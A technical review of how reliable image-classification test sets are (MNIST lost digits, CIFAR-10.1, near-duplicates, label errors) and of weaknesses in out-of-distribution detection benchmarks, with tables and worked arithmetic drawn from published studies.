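| Classifier trained on MNIST | Error on the usual 10,000 digits | Error on the 50,000 lost digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of three convolutional networks | 0.24% | 0.32% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
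| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| Convolutional network from a public MNIST challenge | 0.86% | 0.97% |
| Support-vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| Fully connected network | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |

Only two adjacent pairs in the table swap places: VGG-11 with ResNet-18, and LeNet-5 with the challenge network. On the usual test set, the two networks in each pair were only four errors apart. For nearest neighbours and the support-vector machine, the settings that worked best on the usual digits also worked best on the lost ones.

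### Why rankings outlast absolute scores

If a classifier misreads a share ν of n test images, the usual 95% interval for its true error rate is about

ν ± 2 · √(ν(1 − ν) / n)

For an error rate of 1% on 10,000 images, this gives a margin of 0.2 percentage points either way, or 80 to 120 errors. Two classifiers would need to differ by about 40 errors for their intervals not to overlap.

Comparing them image by image is much more sensitive. Let n₁₂ be the number of images that only classifier 1 gets wrong, and n₂₁ the number that only classifier 2 gets wrong. Classifier 1 is worse, with 95% confidence, if

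n₁₂ − n₂₁ ≥ 1.7 · √(n₁₂ + n₂₁)

When two models are tested on the same images, those that both get right or both get wrong don't contribute to the difference between their error rates. An unusually easy batch of test digits therefore lowers both error rates but has little effect on the difference.

In the most favourable case, classifier 1 misreads four digits that classifier 2 reads correctly, and they agree on everything else. The difference of 4 is larger than 1.7 × √4 = 3.4, so four errors are enough. The formula is an approximation, and an exact test would require five, since four coin tosses all come up heads one time in 16. Real classifiers also disagree more often than this. In an example from Yadav and Bottou, one classifier makes 200 errors, 40 of which the other avoids, and the other makes 170, 10 of which the first avoids. The difference of 30 is well above the 12 required, but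 a difference of four would have been too small. This is probably why the two pairs in the table could swap places.

Paired comparisons are also more reliable when researchers reuse the test set. Each new experiment is another chance to be misled by luck, so the margin of error has to grow with the number of experiments. After 50 experiments, the interval for the 200-error classifier is 2% ± 0.5%, too wide to distinguish it from the other classifier. The paired conclusion would still hold if it were one of more than 4,500 comparisons.

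### Two different halves

Yadav and Bottou traced each MNIST digit to its writer and found that the test set is not in random order. High-school students wrote the first 5,001 digits, and only 48 census workers wrote the other 4,999. The census workers' digits are much cleaner and account for few of the errors. LeCun and colleagues say on the MNIST website that the cleaner digits come first, but Yadav and Bottou's order is more reliable because it comes from matching the images.

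Testing on only the first 1,000 images to save time therefore covers only students' digits, and probably gives a higher error rate than the full set would. The last 1,000 come from about ten people. Similarly, if a researcher sets a detector's threshold to accept 95% of the first half and then tests on the second half, the detector will probably accept more than 95% of those cleaner digits. Drawing the sample at random avoids the problem.

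The training set is also ordered, with students' and census workers' digits alternating for most of it and the census workers' digits grouped by writer. Half of the images in a batch of consecutive digits are therefore likely to come from one person, so Yadav and Bottou recommend shuffling before training.

The small number of census workers in the public test set may also explain some of the extra errors on the lost digits. According to *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025), 535 people wrote MNIST's full test set. Since 250 were students, about 285 must have been census workers, and the public test set includes only 48 of them, about a sixth. If those 48 happened to write more neatly than their colleagues, the lost digits would be harder even if nobody had ever reused the test set. Yadav and Bottou conclude that wear from reuse is real but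 much milder than many researchers feared, and this possible difference in handwriting is another reason to think it is mild.

### New photographs and near-duplicates in CIFAR-10

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, had already run a similar check for photographs. CIFAR-10 had no lost test images, so they collected new ones the way its makers had chosen the originals. They found the search keywords behind each class, such as "stealth bomber" for airplanes, and picked about 2,000 new images with the same mix of keywords from 80 Million Tiny Images to form a new test set, CIFAR-10.1. One of them chose the images by following the original instructions for labellers, and another checked the choices.

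Accuracy fell much more than on the lost digits. Typical VGG and ResNet networks dropped from about 93% to 85%. In a later study, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), the best network fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and the results closely followed a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7%

A network that scores one point higher than another on the old test images scores about 1.7 points higher on the new ones. If the progress had come from tuning on the test set, the newer networks' advantage should have shrunk on the new images, but it grew. The networks' ranking also stayed nearly the same.

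The most likely cause is that the new images are slightly harder. Suppose every classifier misclassifies hard images five times as often as easy ones, and hard images make up 10% of the old set and 30% of the new one. A classifier with an error rate of e on easy images then has a total error rate of 1.4e on the old set and 2.2e on the new one. Every classifier's error rate rises by more than half, but their ranking stays the same. Real networks' error rates rose less uniformly, by a factor of 1.7 for the weakest and about 3 for some of the strongest. Recht and colleagues also tested other explanations, but retuning one network recovered only 0.6 points, and adding half of the new images to its training set recovered even less.

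Another flaw in CIFAR-10 is that some test images are almost copies of training images. In *Do we train on test data?* (Barz and Denzler, 2019), a program found the most similar training image for each test image, and a person checked the closest pairs. Barz and Denzler found 286 test images with a near-duplicate in the training set and 39 with one elsewhere in the test set, together 3.25% of the test images. In CIFAR-100 the share was 10%. Recht and colleagues used a looser definition and counted about 800 such test images in CIFAR-10, or 8%.

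A network can classify such a test image correctly by memorizing its near-duplicate in the training set. ResNet-110 made no errors on the 286 images, compared with 5.3% on the whole test set. Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new photographs to make ciFAIR, and error rose by an average of 0.41 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 2.73 for CIFAR-100. Only two of the six networks swapped ranks on CIFAR-10, and their original results had differed by a single image.

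Near-duplicates should also help a nearest-neighbour detector, because they lie unusually close to the training data. Only 2.9% of CIFAR-10's test images have a near-duplicate in the training set, so they can raise an AUROC by at most 0.029, which is still more than the gap between many pairs of methods. MNIST does not have this problem, because Yadav and Bottou found only three duplicate digits in the entire NIST archive, and MNIST's makers had removed the one that would have been included.

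### How many labels are wrong?

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), the best-known audit, used a program to pick out suspicious images. The program trained a classifier, obtained its predictions for images it had not been trained on, and estimated how often people confuse each pair of classes. It then flagged the images for which the predictions most strongly favored a label other than the given one. Five people looked at each flagged image, and the given label counted as wrong if fewer than three agreed with it.

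| Test set | Flagged | Confirmed wrong | Majority chose the program's label | Share of test set confirmed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 15 | 10 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 54 | 18 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 585 | 318 | 5.85% |

These shares are lower limits because nobody checked the images that the program did not flag. On ImageNet, experts reviewed a sample of unflagged images and rejected 16% of the labels, which raised the estimated error rate from 6% to nearly 20%. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) found a similar gap for scanned documents. Automatic detection estimated that 2% to 6% of test labels were wrong, while human reviewers found 11.8% wrong or doubtful. Automatic detection misses mistakes that are common throughout the data because the classifier learns them.

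*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used about 50 human votes per CIFAR-10 test image and found that the most common vote contradicts the label on 0.8% of the images, or about 80. On MNIST, the best ensemble in the table of lost digits disagreed with only 24 of the usual test labels, so there can hardly be many more than 24 wrong labels, unless the ensemble had learned to make the same mistakes.

The training sets also contain labelling errors. *Confident Learning* (2019) found blatant ones in MNIST, and *Identifying Mislabeled Instances in Classification Datasets* (2019) found some in Fashion-MNIST, including a dress labelled as a pullover.

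Northcutt and colleagues found that removing the wrong test labels left the ranking of classifiers unchanged. But on the mislabelled images alone, the networks that scored best against the wrong labels scored worst against the corrected labels. The CIFAR-10 result rests on only 18 images, but the same pattern appeared on 1,428 ImageNet images.

A more recent audit, *When VLMs Meet Image Classification* (Pang, Tan and colleagues, 2025), combined label-checking programs with four models that take both images and text. On MNIST, those models had estimated accuracies of 0.58 to 0.82, compared with 0.99 for an established label-checking program. The estimates used only the first 100 images, which in MNIST's test set are all students' digits.

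### Detecting errors when there are hardly any

VGG-11 misclassified only 37 of the standard test digits. Moving one of them from the lowest score to the highest therefore changes the AUROC for error detection by 1/37, or about 0.027, which is enough to reverse the ranking of two good detectors.

Wrong labels make this worse because mislabelled images tend to be counted as errors. If a clear 4 is labelled 9, a classifier that confidently answers 4 counts as wrong, and a detector that accepts the answer counts as having missed an error. Guo measured this effect on ImageNet, using 1,892 images that 66 classifiers all got wrong. Of those with a clear verdict from human relabelling, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images.

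Suppose a classifier correctly reads the ten MNIST digits for which people agreed on a new label. The test counts all ten as errors. Suppose also that a detector is perfect on the other errors but scores these ten like any other clear digit, so that each has an even chance of scoring below a correctly read one. If the classifier has n errors in total, the detector's AUROC is

1 − 10 / (2n)

A perfect detector would score 0.97 for a network with 169 errors, like the one Hendrycks and Gimpel used, but 0.86 for VGG-11 and 0.79 for the ensemble with 24 errors. Its score falls as the classifier improves. Some of the ten digits are probably less clear than assumed here, so the real effect may be smaller.

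With so few errors, a researcher can look at all of them and correct the labels. The lost digits also help because VGG-11 misclassifies 0.53% of them, which provides about 265 errors to detect instead of 37. The labels of the lost digits need checking too.

### Wrong training labels and unfamiliar images

Tests with unfamiliar images use only the source of each image, not its class label. Wrong training labels can still make detection worse, because the detector relies on a classifier that learned from them. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, in *A noisy elephant in the room* (2024), tested 20 detectors on 396 classifiers. Many of the classifiers had learned from CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 in which three people relabelled each image. In CIFAR-10N, 9% of the labels were wrong when chosen by majority, 17% when taken from one person at random, and 40% when taken from the worst answer.

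When 9% of the labels were wrong, the median AUROC across all classifiers and detectors fell by more than 5%. The next table shows the median result over seven unfamiliar sets for the best classifier of each kind.

| Detector | Clean labels | 9% wrong | 17% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.913 | 0.852 | 0.851 | 0.825 |
| Energy | 0.913 | 0.849 | 0.899 | 0.830 |
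| Mahalanobis | 0.961 | 0.879 | 0.924 | 0.867 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.936 | 0.901 | 0.877 | 0.863 |
| Correlations between features (GRAM) | 0.945 | 0.895 | 0.888 | 0.886 |

Choosing the best classifier makes these numbers somewhat erratic, which is probably why some of them rise between 9% and 17%. Distance-based methods generally held up best, perhaps because they depend less on the predicted class. But GRAM and one version of the Mahalanobis score did well only with some network designs and were often worse than guessing with others.

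Much of the damage comes from familiar images that the classifier gets wrong. If e is the classifier's error rate, the overall AUROC splits exactly into two parts:

AUROC = (1 − e) · AUROC for correctly classified images + e · AUROC for misclassified images

Softmax confidence had a median AUROC of about 0.5, roughly chance level, at separating misclassified familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Only four of the 20 detectors had a median of at least 0.6. If a detector scores 0.95 on correctly classified images and 0.5 on misclassified ones, its overall AUROC is 0.815 when the classifier's error rate is 30%. At an error rate of 0.4%, typical of a good MNIST network, the overall AUROC is 0.948, so the weakness barely affects it. A high AUROC on MNIST is therefore almost no evidence of how a detector treats familiar images that the classifier gets wrong.

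Al Azad and Ibrahim (2025) found in *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room* that combining training methods designed for wrong labels with existing detectors was not enough. They built a method that corrects the loss and separates the main structure of the data from sparse noise.

Wrong training labels can be hard to notice because a network eventually memorises them. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026), fully trained networks disagreed with at most 1.9% of their CIFAR-10 training labels even when up to 58% were wrong. The paper's method instead checks whether the weights each image would change most fit the pattern for its labelled class. A cat labelled as a dog fits better once relabelled as a cat. The method flagged only about 0.2% of CIFAR-10's standard training labels, far below the 9% at which Humblot-Renaux and colleagues measured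 a clear drop in detector performance. Wrong training labels are therefore unlikely to have distorted published detector results on standard CIFAR-10 by much.

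## Does telling one data set from another measure the right thing?

A detector that cannot tell digits from garments is clearly faulty, but passing this test does not make a detector useful. Two data sets usually differ in brightness, texture and processing as well as content, so a detector can tell them apart without using the content. Critics add that researchers often tune detectors on the same kind of images they test them on, that small details of training determine which detector scores best, and that users mostly need warnings about wrong answers, not unfamiliar images. Holding out classes, adding a third data set and repeating the training address much of this criticism, but every test still depends on which unfamiliar images someone chose.

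### Content or appearance?

Ahmed and Courville (2020), in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, tested how well a detector can do from appearance alone. They fitted a mixture of three Gaussians to the pixel values in each colour channel of CIFAR-10. This model describes how often each brightness occurs but not how the pixels are arranged, so it cannot represent a shape. The table shows its average precision, an estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve.

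| Unfamiliar images | Average precision |
|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 96.8% |
| TinyImageNet, shrunk | 99.0% |
| LSUN (photographs of scenes), cropped | 58.1% |
| LSUN, shrunk | 99.8% |
| iSUN (photographs of scenes), shrunk | 99.2% |
| One CIFAR-10 class held out, average over all ten | 11.2% |

Guessing would score about 10% in the last row, because one test image in ten belongs to the held-out class. The pixel model is therefore nearly useless when only the content changes, although it does very well on four of the five standard pairs. The softmax confidence of a classifier trained on the other nine classes scored 34.9% on the held-out images.

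Both LSUN rows use photographs from the same collection, but the result was 58% with patches cut from the photographs and almost 100% with whole photographs shrunk down. Most of the patches are nearly uniform in colour and texture. Ahmed and Courville think the pixel model assigns them high probability for the same reason that density models assign too much probability to other low-contrast images. Measuring only how many edges an image contains detected the patches with an average precision of about 87.5%.

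Detectors that use a classifier's features also react to appearance. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, tested CIFAR-10 networks on STL-10, a set of photographs that shares nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes. The better of two distance scores separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.80 on a ResNet-50 and 0.77 on a vision transformer. A test that treats STL-10 as unfamiliar counts a detector as correct when it flags a ship, even though "ship" is one of the classifier's classes.

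Whether that alarm is a mistake depends on what the system is for. In Ahmed and Courville's example of a bed in the middle of a kitchen, a program that classifies scenes should flag the picture as unusual, but one that names objects should recognise the bed wherever it stands. A digit reader should ignore the colour of the ink, while a program that looks for altered cheques may need to flag an unexpected colour. For object recognition, Ahmed and Courville want detectors to flag semantic shift and classifiers to cope with covariate shift, such as a new camera or stronger image compression.

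In *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) defend the broader goal of flagging any image that is unlikely to come from the training source, because a low error rate on one source does not guarantee a low error rate on another. This makes sense if a user wants to stop the system whenever its test results no longer apply. But the system would also reject many images that a good classifier would get right.

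The two aims can also conflict during training. In an experiment in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, training a CIFAR-10 network to be unsure about a collection of outside images improved detection on most semantic-shift tests. But it lowered accuracy by over 10% on images of known classes that looked different from the training images.

Holding out classes from a single data set is the best way to avoid the problem of appearance, but the result depends heavily on which class is held out. In Ahmed and Courville's experiments on CIFAR-10, softmax confidence had an average precision of 49.1% when deer were held out and 14.1% when cars were, perhaps because the network took cars for trucks. They therefore recommend holding out each class in turn, and they also propose harder tests made from groups of similar ImageNet classes. Guessing would score 16.7% on both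 the test with six kinds of spider and the one with six kinds of fungus. Softmax confidence scored 21.2% on the spiders and 42.6% on the fungi.

ImageNet-OOD, a newer test set for ImageNet classifiers, is meant to separate new classes from changes in appearance more cleanly than earlier sets. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, plain softmax confidence remains competitive even on such benchmarks.

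Ahmed and Courville still see some use for pairs of data sets, as a preliminary check and as a way to expose strange failures, such as when density models assigned higher likelihoods to digits than to clothes.

### A third data set

A network trained to separate digits from garments will probably do so very well, but this shows little about how it would treat letters. Shafaei and colleagues therefore use three data sets:

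1. Train a classifier, or another model, on the familiar set, for example MNIST.
2. Use a second set, for example notMNIST, to choose the threshold and any other settings that separate familiar from unfamiliar images.
3. Test the finished detector on a third set, for example Fashion-MNIST, mixed with an equal number of new familiar images.
4. Repeat this for all suitable combinations and average the accuracy. Guessing scores 50%.

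One detector tested was a plain two-class network trained to separate the first set from the second. It was almost perfect on new images from those two sets, but its average accuracy fell to 68% when the unfamiliar images came from a third set. If it still accepted nearly every familiar image, it must have caught only about 36% of the unfamiliar ones, since (100% + 36%) / 2 = 68%.

Each method went through the same 308 experiments, with familiar sets ranging from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST to larger photographs. On the smallest images, comparing raw pixels with the nearest training images worked at least as well as more complicated methods. An autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs an image and flags it if the reconstruction is poor, was nearly perfect with MNIST as the familiar set but much worse with more complex sets. PixelCNN++ did worse than guessing in some settings. ODIN did best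 on the larger images but averaged below 80% accuracy there. A more accurate classifier did not reliably give a better detector. Softmax confidence and ODIN both worked better on VGG than on ResNet, although ResNet classified more accurately on average.

The protocol measures accuracy at a single threshold, so it can understate how well the scores rank familiar images above unfamiliar ones. Suppose all familiar images score above 0.9, all images in the second set below 0.5, and all images in the third set between 0.6 and 0.8. The AUROC is 1 for both unfamiliar sets. But a threshold of 0.55, which separates the first two sets perfectly, accepts every image in the third, so accuracy on the familiar and third sets together is 50%. Setting the threshold from familiar images alone would avoid this failure.

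The third set is most useful for methods that fit more than a threshold to unfamiliar images. ODIN's original tests used a temperature and image adjustment chosen separately for each unfamiliar set. When Ahmed and Courville used the same settings throughout, ODIN's average precision on held-out CIFAR-10 classes was 36.6%, against 34.9% for softmax, a much smaller improvement than in the original tests.

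Adding an "anything else" class has the same difficulty. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes a network trained to recognize keyboards, porcupines and a third class made of cups and skyscrapers. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the third class but did badly on hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups.

### The same accuracy but a different winner

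Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski, in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, trained the same ResNet on CIFAR-10 ten times, changing only the random seed. Its average accuracy was 92.7%, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. The table shows the average AUROC over the ten runs, with the gap between the best and worst runs in brackets.

| Score | Against SVHN | Against CIFAR-100 |
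|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.768 (0.500) | 0.643 (0.241) |
| Mahalanobis | 0.783 (0.230) | 0.639 (0.215) |
| Largest softmax probability | 0.858 (0.033) | 0.859 (0.013) |
| Largest logit | 0.844 (0.048) | 0.877 (0.013) |
| Energy | 0.843 (0.048) | 0.878 (0.013) |

Against SVHN, the nearest-neighbours score ranked first of seven in one run and last in another. A researcher with a single network could have reported either result. By comparison, the best method in each OpenOOD test beat the runner-up by only 0.001 to 0.025.

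Szyc and colleagues attribute the difference between the two kinds of score to the small number of training images. The network trains on only 5,000 images per class, but its features have about 2,000 dimensions, so many different arrangements of the features can give equally accurate classifiers. The distances between images differ from one arrangement to another.

But logit scores were not stable under every change. When the largest logit was used as the score, three public versions of ResNet with accuracies between 92.9% and 94.5% had AUROCs of 0.89, 0.80 and 0.70 against SVHN. Data augmentation, the random changes to images during training, mattered even more. The energy score reached 0.93 with random cropping and padding but only 0.29 with MixUp, which blends pairs of training images. Switching to MixUp also lowered the classifier's accuracy from 94.0% to 89.4%. In a test on news articles,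 softmax confidence was the least stable score, with a gap of 0.36 over eight runs of the language model BERT.

These results justify repeating experiments, but not dismissing every ranking. Against CIFAR-100, energy, the largest logit and softmax confidence ranked first, second and third in all ten runs. Drawing a different sample of unfamiliar images changed the AUROC by only about 0.01. Szyc and colleagues recommend training several networks and reporting confidence intervals, which takes a lot of compute for large networks but is easy for digit classifiers.

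### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would do the wrong job. They think a monitor should reject an image if, and only if, the classifier gets it wrong. The two goals differ in two of the four possible cases:

| Image | Classifier's answer | A perfect detector of unfamiliar images | A perfect error monitor |
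|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Right | Accepts | Accepts |
| Familiar | Wrong | Accepts | Rejects |
| Unfamiliar | Right | Rejects | Accepts |
| Unfamiliar | Wrong | Rejects | Rejects |

Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector by giving it the true source of every image. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN as familiar sets and combined each with nine unfamiliar sets. Three of the nine had new classes, three had a changed look and three had adversarial changes. With two network designs, this gave 54 combinations. The perfect detector caught less than 93% of the classifier's errors in the median case for new classes, and the results were worse for changed looks and adversarial changes.

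Simple arithmetic explains much of this. If a test has equal numbers of familiar images and images from new classes, and the classifier gets a share e of the familiar ones wrong, a perfect detector of unfamiliar images catches

1 / (1 + e)

of all errors. This is 93% when e is 7.5%. For the MNIST network with 44 errors, it is 99.6%, so digits almost hide the difference between the two goals. The difference returns when unfamiliar images are rare. With 10,000 digits and only 100 garments, the same perfect detector catches 100 of 144 errors, or 69%.

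A detector that separates two data sets perfectly can also reject many correct answers. The plain network in Mu and Gilmer's tests classified 91.7% of foggy digits correctly. If the aim is to catch errors, a detector that flags every foggy digit is therefore wrong about 11 times in 12. It is unclear how much an image must change before it should count as unfamiliar. In one of Guérin and colleagues' examples, brightening CIFAR-10 images lowered accuracy by about 13 points, but the network still classified more than 80% of them correctly.

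The choice of goal also affects which method looks best. When Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, the ranking changed depending on whether the goal was to catch errors or unfamiliar images. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the features of training images and rejects any image that falls outside them, caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out in the same way on unfamiliar images. Drawing the boxes around only the correctly classified training images raised the share of errors it caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no effect on false alarms.

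This argument has good replies. When the unfamiliar images all show new classes, every answer the classifier gives for them is wrong, so a perfect detector never rejects a correct answer. OpenOOD limits OOD detection to this case. The detector still misses ordinary errors, but one can use a second score to look for those. An unfamiliar image can also be interesting in itself. Ahmed and Courville mention surveys of plants and animals, where an unknown species should go to an expert because it may be a discovery. Shafaei and colleagues separate the detector from the classifier so that the detector does not depend on which images a particular network gets wrong.

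For somebody who acts on the classifier's answers, detecting errors is a better goal than telling data sets apart. Choosing data sets is still a problem, though, because tests of error detection also need unfamiliar images. Guérin and colleagues, who recommend including unfamiliar images in these tests, took theirs from the usual collections.

### Can a classifier recognise what it never learned?

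*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* makes the more fundamental objection that a classifier may never learn the features needed to recognise an unfamiliar input. Training rewards features that separate the known classes from each other. A network that only has to distinguish cats from aeroplanes and trucks doesn't need a feature that separates cats from dogs, so it may not learn one. If cats and dogs then have the same features, no score calculated from those features can separate them, including scores based on the logits, which the network calculates from the features.

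The paper demonstrates this with a ResNet-18 trained on exactly those three classes. It classified them with 95% accuracy, but the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537, hardly better than guessing. The two scores also don't directly measure whether an image is unfamiliar. A distance score measures whether the image's features are unusual, and a confidence score measures whether the choice between known classes is uncertain. An unfamiliar image can have ordinary features and still be confidently assigned to a known class.

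To see how much information the features contain, the researchers trained a linear classifier on features from both ImageNet and an unfamiliar set, then tested it on new images from both. Ordinary detectors don't have the advantage of training on the unfamiliar set. With ImageNet-OOD as that set, the classifier still made errors, and the error rate stayed above 5% even with features from a very large network pre-trained on internet-scale data. The researchers call this error irreducible for any method that uses the features. That is slightly too strong, since a non-linear classifier might do better.

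Ordinary detectors did worse than this limit, partly because they had no way to select the right features. Keeping only the principal components that worked best for a particular unfamiliar set raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 0.10 on average. But for one network, the components that helped with ImageNet-OOD made the score worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals.

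Networks also often make uncertain predictions on familiar images. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so uncertainty about the label is reasonable. Confidence scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The scores did no better than guessing on images of striped textures, which the networks classified as confidently as familiar images.

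Measuring epistemic uncertainty does not solve the problem in principle. With unlimited training data, all plausible networks would agree about the known classes and their disagreement would vanish, but unfamiliar images would still exist. In an experiment with three classes, a Bayesian method became worse at detection as the training set grew. Disagreement can still help with realistic amounts of data, and ensembles were among the best methods on OpenOOD's near sets.

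The dog experiment is close to a worst case for learning what a detector needs, because there are very few known classes and one closely resembles the unknown class. Ahmed and Courville also held out dogs, but trained on all nine other CIFAR-10 classes. Softmax confidence then had an average precision of 25.4%, poor but well above the 10% expected from guessing. In OpenOOD's tests on MNIST, softmax confidence separated held-out digits from familiar ones well, so classifiers evidently learn more than the minimum, at least on digits.

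Training can also encourage a network to learn more. Ahmed and Courville added a second output layer that predicted how far an image had been rotated, while the first still named the object. Average precision in detecting held-out CIFAR-10 classes rose from 34.9% to 40.2%, and accuracy on the familiar classes rose from 96.0% to 96.8%. Hiding part of each training image also raised accuracy, to 96.3%, but average precision fell slightly, to 34.4%, so better accuracy alone was not enough to improve detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* accepts that pre-training on many classes usually improves detection.

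Balachandran's results suggest that the missing information is often not the main difficulty. Across 19 settings with images, text and documents, a linear classifier trained with labelled unfamiliar examples reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00. The best detector without such examples usually scored 0.02 to 0.10 lower when the unfamiliar class was close to the familiar ones, and 0.29 lower in the hardest case. The objection therefore shows that a detector that succeeds on one pair of data sets may fail on another, but not that detectors based on classifiers generally fail.

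### Near to what?

Researchers often respond to criticism that a test is too easy by reporting results for "near" and "far" sets separately, but they disagree about which sets are near and which are far, even for MNIST. OpenOOD classifies Fashion-MNIST as near, while Valdenegro-Toro classifies it as far. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that the field has no measure of nearness independent of a particular network.

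One proposal is to compare images with the training set by both how they look and what they show. Near images look like the training images but show something else, shifted images look different but show the same things, and far images differ in both ways. On this view, the disagreement about Fashion-MNIST is mostly about whether a pale garment on a black background looks like a handwritten digit. By these definitions, STL-10 is mostly a shifted version of CIFAR-10, although Balachandran lists it as near.

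A set could instead be called near if it is hard to detect, but which sets count as near would then depend on the network. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, Balachandran's better distance score had an AUROC of 0.98 on MNIST digits and 0.64 on CIFAR-10 photographs. For a vision transformer trained on the same images, the score had an AUROC of 0.75 on the digits and 0.92 on the photographs, so the supposedly far digits were harder to detect than the near photographs. A paper should therefore report the result for each unfamiliar set separately.

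### Generated images

Mukhoti and colleagues tried to make near images without using a second data set. They trained a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images. Its loss is lowest when an image looks real to a competing network, resembles the training images and makes several classifiers disagree. For MNIST, the classifiers were LeNet, AlexNet, VGG-11 and ResNet-18. The researchers take disagreement as a sign that an image belongs to no known class. They kept only images with moderate disagreement, because very low disagreement suggests a familiar digit and very high disagreement suggests an image that is too strange.

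The generated images were much harder to detect than the usual unfamiliar sets. With a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 0.81 on SVHN, 0.79 on CIFAR-10 and 0.56 on generated images. Four vision transformers trained on ImageNet also did worse on generated images than on the conventional test, ImageNet-O, a collection of photographs from classes outside ImageNet's 1,000. The four models ranked in the same order on both tests.

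| Vision transformer | ImageNet-O | Generated near images |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L-16 | 0.914 | 0.847 |
| ViT-L-32 | 0.905 | 0.817 |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.892 | 0.806 |
| ViT-B-32 | 0.849 | 0.770 |

Mukhoti and colleagues report that the order was also broadly the same on MNIST and CIFAR. They conclude that researchers may not need a separate unfamiliar set to compare models. This is encouraging for conventional pairs, because their rankings seem to hold on a harder test, but the evidence covers comparisons between networks more than between scores. The agreement also cannot show that either test predicts performance in use. Mukhoti and colleagues assume that the conventional tests do, and validate the generated images by checking that they give similar results.

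The selection method could also favour some detectors. The images were selected because classifiers disagreed about them, and disagreement is what an ensemble measures. Mukhoti and colleagues reduced this risk by training separate ensembles for the evaluation. They used networks rather than people to check that the generated images did not belong to known classes.

### Adjacent classes

*Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2025) proposes an "adjacent" test for detectors that learn without class labels. The test randomly divides the classes of one data set into familiar and unfamiliar ones. It resembles older tests with held-out classes, but is meant to expose a particular weakness that tests using pairs of data sets can miss.

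Many methods that train without labels learn from a substitute task, such as recognising that two altered copies come from the same image. Suppose the task is to estimate an image's brightness, and that brightness is unrelated to which digit the image shows. A network that keeps only the information this task requires discards the digit's shape. It may still separate MNIST from brighter photographs, but it cannot tell known digits from held-out ones.

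Yang and colleagues prove a general version of this. They consider images made of two independent parts and a substitute task that depends only on the first. If the network keeps only the information this task needs, its features contain no information about labels that depend on the second part, a result they call label blindness. Choosing different familiar classes does not help, because that choice also depends on the second part.

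They also use Fano's inequality to describe what happens when a little information remains:

H_b(P) + P · log(K − 1) ≥ H(y) − I(x; y)

Here P is the chance of predicting the label wrongly, H_b(P) is the uncertainty about whether an error occurs, and K is the number of classes. The uncertainty about the label is H(y), and I(x; y) is the information that the features x give about the label. If ten digits are equally common and the features give no information about them, P must be at least 0.9, the error rate of random guessing. As the information increases, the lowest possible error rate falls.

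The theorem's conditions are strict, and the features of a real network usually keep some information that its task does not require. But Yang and colleagues report that existing methods that don't use labels failed under similar conditions, and that ordinary benchmarks did not reveal the failure. In one example, the task was to detect unfamiliar facial expressions, but the network made little use of the mouth and eyebrows. The result is a good reason to test such methods on held-out classes, though it is much weaker evidence about classifiers trained with labels.

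### When the "unfamiliar" class is familiar

It is also easier to make mistakes when building a hard test. Balachandran tested a detector on scanned documents and got an AUROC of 0.326, far below chance. The test treated memos as unfamiliar, but the classifier had learned memos as one of its classes, and the detector's familiar examples included them. The detector correctly rated memos as familiar, but the test counted this as failure. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the classifier, the AUROC on memos was 0.911.

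Balachandran turned this into a check that does not require retraining the classifier. It raises an alarm when a linear classifier trained on labelled examples separates the two groups with an AUROC of at least 0.95 and the better of two distance scores stays below 0.65. Together, these conditions show that the features contain the necessary information but the detector cannot use it. In tests with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the check caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks, missing two that involved cats, and raised one false alarm in 32 clean settings.

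The same check flagged only one of 24 standard combinations of image sets and networks, the ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar set. Balachandran considers this a false alarm, because no CIFAR-10 images were among the familiar examples and the two sets are hard to separate. Researchers usually take unfamiliar images from a different collection, which avoids this kind of leak.

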